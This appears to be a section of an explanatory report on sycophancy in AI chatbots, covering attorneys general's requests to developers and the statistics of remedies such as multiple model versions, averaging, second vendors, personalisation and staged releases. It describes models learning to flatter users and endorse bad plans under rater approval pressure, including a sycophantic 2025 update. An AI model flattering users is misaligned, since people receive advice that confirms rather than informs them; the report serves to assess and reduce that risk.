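- test models for harmful sycophancy before offering them to the public, and publish the results before the release
- let independent researchers evaluate models before release and publish their findings without the company's approval
- recall a product if the company can't stem dangerous outputs
- publish a timeline for responding to problems, for example within 24 hours for high-risk outputs
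- log incidents publicly and describe the changes to training that followed
- tell users promptly and directly if they were exposed to potentially harmful outputs

Other requests concern the approval pressure itself. The attorneys general want companies to provide training about sycophancy to the people who rate a model's answers, keep safety decisions separate from revenue, and judge executives on safety as well as growth.

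Recall and notification work much better for a single model than for a profession. A developer knows which accounts used a version, while nobody could write to every patient whose doctor had a habit of pleasing patients. But users would learn very little from a notice sent to all 500 million of them, so the developer would still have to find the conversations that went wrong. A recall also helps only if the developer has a better version to restore, and the version that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was itself somewhat sycophantic.

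The attorneys general asked the companies to commit to the changes by 16 January 2026. The letter doesn't create new legal duties, but its signatories argued that sycophantic outputs might already break state laws on defective products, unfair practices and warnings to consumers. An assessor can use the requests as questions for a developer, without assuming that any company has agreed to them.

### Running several versions at once

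A developer could keep four versions in service and assign users to them at random. If each version has an independent 10% chance of having a pleasing habit, the chance that every user encounters the habit falls from 10% with one version to 0.01% with four. The expected number of users who encounter it stays the same, and the chance that at least some do rises from 10% to 34%. Random assignment also gives the developer a lasting comparison group.

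Testing is harder with several versions, however. Suppose the developer can run 40,000 test conversations to find a habit that appears once in 10,000 conversations. With one version, the developer has a 98% chance of seeing the habit. If it splits the tests evenly among four versions, its chance of seeing the habit in any given affected version falls to 63%.

The calculation also assumes that the four versions acquire habits independently. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) studied whether a developer with a single set of training data can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. They found that this depends on where the failures come from.

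Training involves some randomness, such as the order in which a model sees its examples. Suppose a training run has a 20% chance of producing a model that fails a certain user. If that chance comes entirely from randomness within each run, three models trained on the same data will all fail the user 0.8% of the time. If it comes entirely from the data, because one in five possible datasets would always produce a model that fails the user, all three will fail 20% of the time.

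Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for training methods whose results depend little on which sample of data they receive. With the randomness held fixed, two samples from the same source must lead to different answers on a given case with a probability of at most *ρ*. If a single run fails on that case with a probability *q* below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √*ρ* of possible datasets:

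chance that all *k* runs fail ≤ (2*q* + √*ρ*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With *q* at 0.1 and *ρ* at 0.01, the chance that three runs all fail is at most 2.7% for at least 90% of datasets. A method that gives steady results still produces varied models because its remaining errors must come mainly from the randomness within each run, which the developer can draw again.

Such methods need a lot of data, so Cohen and colleagues consider it more practical to train each model on a separate part of a larger dataset. If the parts are independent, the chance that all *k* models fail is *q*<sup>*k*</sup>. The developer has to collect more data or train each model on less.

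Training more models can't make up for information missing from their shared data. If one person in 10,000 belongs to a group with unusual needs, a random sample of 10,000 people will include nobody from that group about 37% of the time. When that happens, every model trained on the sample could fail the group in the same way. Reducing the chance of missing the group to 1% takes about 4.6 times as much data, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 6.9 times as much.

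A shared base model causes a similar problem. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of having a blind spot that makes every model built on it fail a certain user, and that without the blind spot each model fails that user 10% of the time. Three models will all fail about 0.7% of the time if they are built on separate base models, and about 10% of the time if they share one. Repeating only the later training generally can't fix this. Yao and colleagues found that base models already give weight to a claim in the user's question, so models built on the same base may well share that tendency.

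Approval pressure adds a more important limit, because the guarantee covers only cases that a single run usually gets right. If raters consistently prefer agreement on some question, most runs will learn to agree, even when each is trained on fresh data from the same raters. When each independent run has a 90% chance of learning to flatter, three runs will all do so 73% of the time. Separate training therefore protects against accidental errors much better than against rewarded ones. The theory also covers only yes-or-no classification with a known right answer, so its percentages aren't forecasts for chatbots.

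### Merging several models into one

A developer could instead have several models assess each plan and combine their verdicts. Hedden and Raghavan tested this idea by simulating hiring with 1,000 candidates and firms that could estimate each candidate's quality only with random error. Firms did worst when they all used one firm's estimate, better when each used its own, and best, by a small margin, when they all used the average of everyone's estimates. Averaging lets every decision use all the available information instead of only one firm's share.

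Combining models improves each answer, but the answers that different users get are as correlated as before, because everyone depends on the same combination. It also does not remove errors that the models share.

The developer also has to choose how to combine the verdicts. If three independent models each endorse 20% of bad plans, a majority vote roughly halves that rate, as it did for the judges of flattery. Warning the user whenever any model objects cuts the rate to 0.8%. But if each model also objects to 20% of good plans, this rule will discourage 49% of the people whose plans are sound.

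Hedden and Raghavan point out that averaging can make a system harder to game, because a trick that works on one component moves the combined score only a little. But they doubt that merging is always practical. To merge the judgements of many hiring managers, a company would have to keep asking all of them, which might defeat the purpose of building an algorithm. A chatbot company would have to pay to run several models on each request, so it may be better to reserve averaging for high-stakes advice.

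### Using several vendors

When people use models from different companies, one company's mistake affects fewer of them at once. Someone who relied on a rival's chatbot in April 2025 was unaffected by OpenAI's update, and a business with a second vendor could have switched models the day it noticed the problem. To switch safely, the business would need to have already tested the second model with the instructions and kinds of requests it uses.

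Changing vendors helps less with problems whose causes companies share. Companies train on similar text and seek the approval of similar users, and their models often make the same mistakes. Like the five doctors under a shared pressure, two vendors can both get worse while the difference between them remains. If their models endorse 10% and 30% of bad plans, and the log odds of endorsement rise by 1 for each, the rates become 23% and 54%. A buyer who only compared the two models could miss that both had become worse.

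A buyer can look for vendors that differ in what they reward their models for. A company that relies mainly on expert checks is more likely to resist approval pressure than one that relies on thumbs-up ratings, even if their models currently score the same on a sycophancy test.

### Personalised models

Personalisation can make a single product behave differently for each user. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, modelled when this preserves variety in people's writing. They assumed that each writer has a preferred style but is drawn towards the style of the AI model that helps them, with a strength *λ* from 0 to 1. If everyone uses the same model and feels the same pull, the difference between any two writers eventually shrinks to 1 − *λ* of its original size, or a fifth when *λ* is 0.8.

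With personalised models, much depends on whose writing the updates use. Let *ρ* here be the share of the new material that comes from the user's own text, with the rest coming from the whole population. The differences that remain are then:

remaining share = (1 − *λ*) ÷ (1 − *ρλ*)

When *λ* is 0.8 and *ρ* is two-thirds, 43% of the difference between writers remains. When *ρ* is 0, 20% remains, the same as with one shared model, so giving everybody a "personal" model preserves no more of the difference if all the models learn from the same population. When *ρ* is 1, all of it remains. In a simulation of 100 writers whose susceptibility to the model varied, Thejaswi and colleagues found about three times as much diversity with *ρ* at 1 as with *ρ* at 0.

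When *ρ* is 1, each personalised model ends up with exactly the style its user preferred from the start. This is harmless if the user likes short sentences, but worrying for advice. If the model adapted to opinions in the same way, advice would vary between users, but no user would hear a view that differed from their own. Someone who dreams of owning a restaurant, for example, would get advice that favours the idea.

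Personalisation can therefore make a model's answers less correlated across users but more correlated with what each user already believes. Thejaswi and colleagues modelled writing style and didn't study flattery, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving a model the user's profile increases inappropriate agreement. A developer can reduce the risk by personalising tone and format while withholding the profile when the model judges a plan.

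Thejaswi and colleagues also found a reason why people left to themselves may preserve too little variety. In their model, writers weigh the benefit of sounding like everyone else against the loss of their own voice, but they ignore the value their distinctiveness has for others. With one plausible-looking set of parameters, each writer moves halfway towards the common style and diversity falls to a quarter of its best level, although the group would be better off if nobody moved. Choosing a chatbot could work similarly. Someone who switches to the most popular one probably doesn't consider that their friends can no longer get a different answer by asking them.

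### Choosing a remedy for each kind of habit

An assessor seldom knows beforehand what kind of habit a version will have, so the checks below should be ready before release. The assessor can then use the evidence to decide which remedy to rely on.

**If the habit is sudden and common**, a staged release is the best remedy. The assessor should ask the developer what share of users gets the version first, for how long, and what result would stop the release. If only a fall in user approval would stop it, the trial offers no protection against flattery. A better plan is to compare the new version's advice with the old version's, allow testers to block the launch if they are uneasy, and keep the old version ready to restore. A business that can't wait for the developer to act can use a second vendor as a fallback.

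Staging each update won't stop a habit that grows gradually. Suppose a developer blocks any version that endorses bad plans at a rate more than 2 percentage points above its predecessor's. Ten updates that each add 1.5 points would all pass, for a total rise of 15 points. A limit of 5 points above a fixed early version would block the fourth update. The developer should then reduce the weight of user ratings in the reward, because restoring last month's version would remove only the latest increase. Adding vendors helps little if the same users are pushing all of them in the same direction.

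Neither a small trial nor an average score is likely to reveal the habit if it is rare and confined to some users. A 1% release that reaches 5 million people includes about 500 members of a group that makes up one user in 10,000. If the version failed all of them, the overall failure rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points. The assessor should test with the profiles, languages and kinds of request that seem most likely to cause trouble, and ask the developer to report results for each group separately.

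Once the developer has found the group, it can switch off the profile in the affected conversations, or send them to another model that has passed tests with the same group, instead of withdrawing the version from everyone. It should also collect examples from that group with verdicts from someone other than the user, because retraining on the old data may reproduce the failure.
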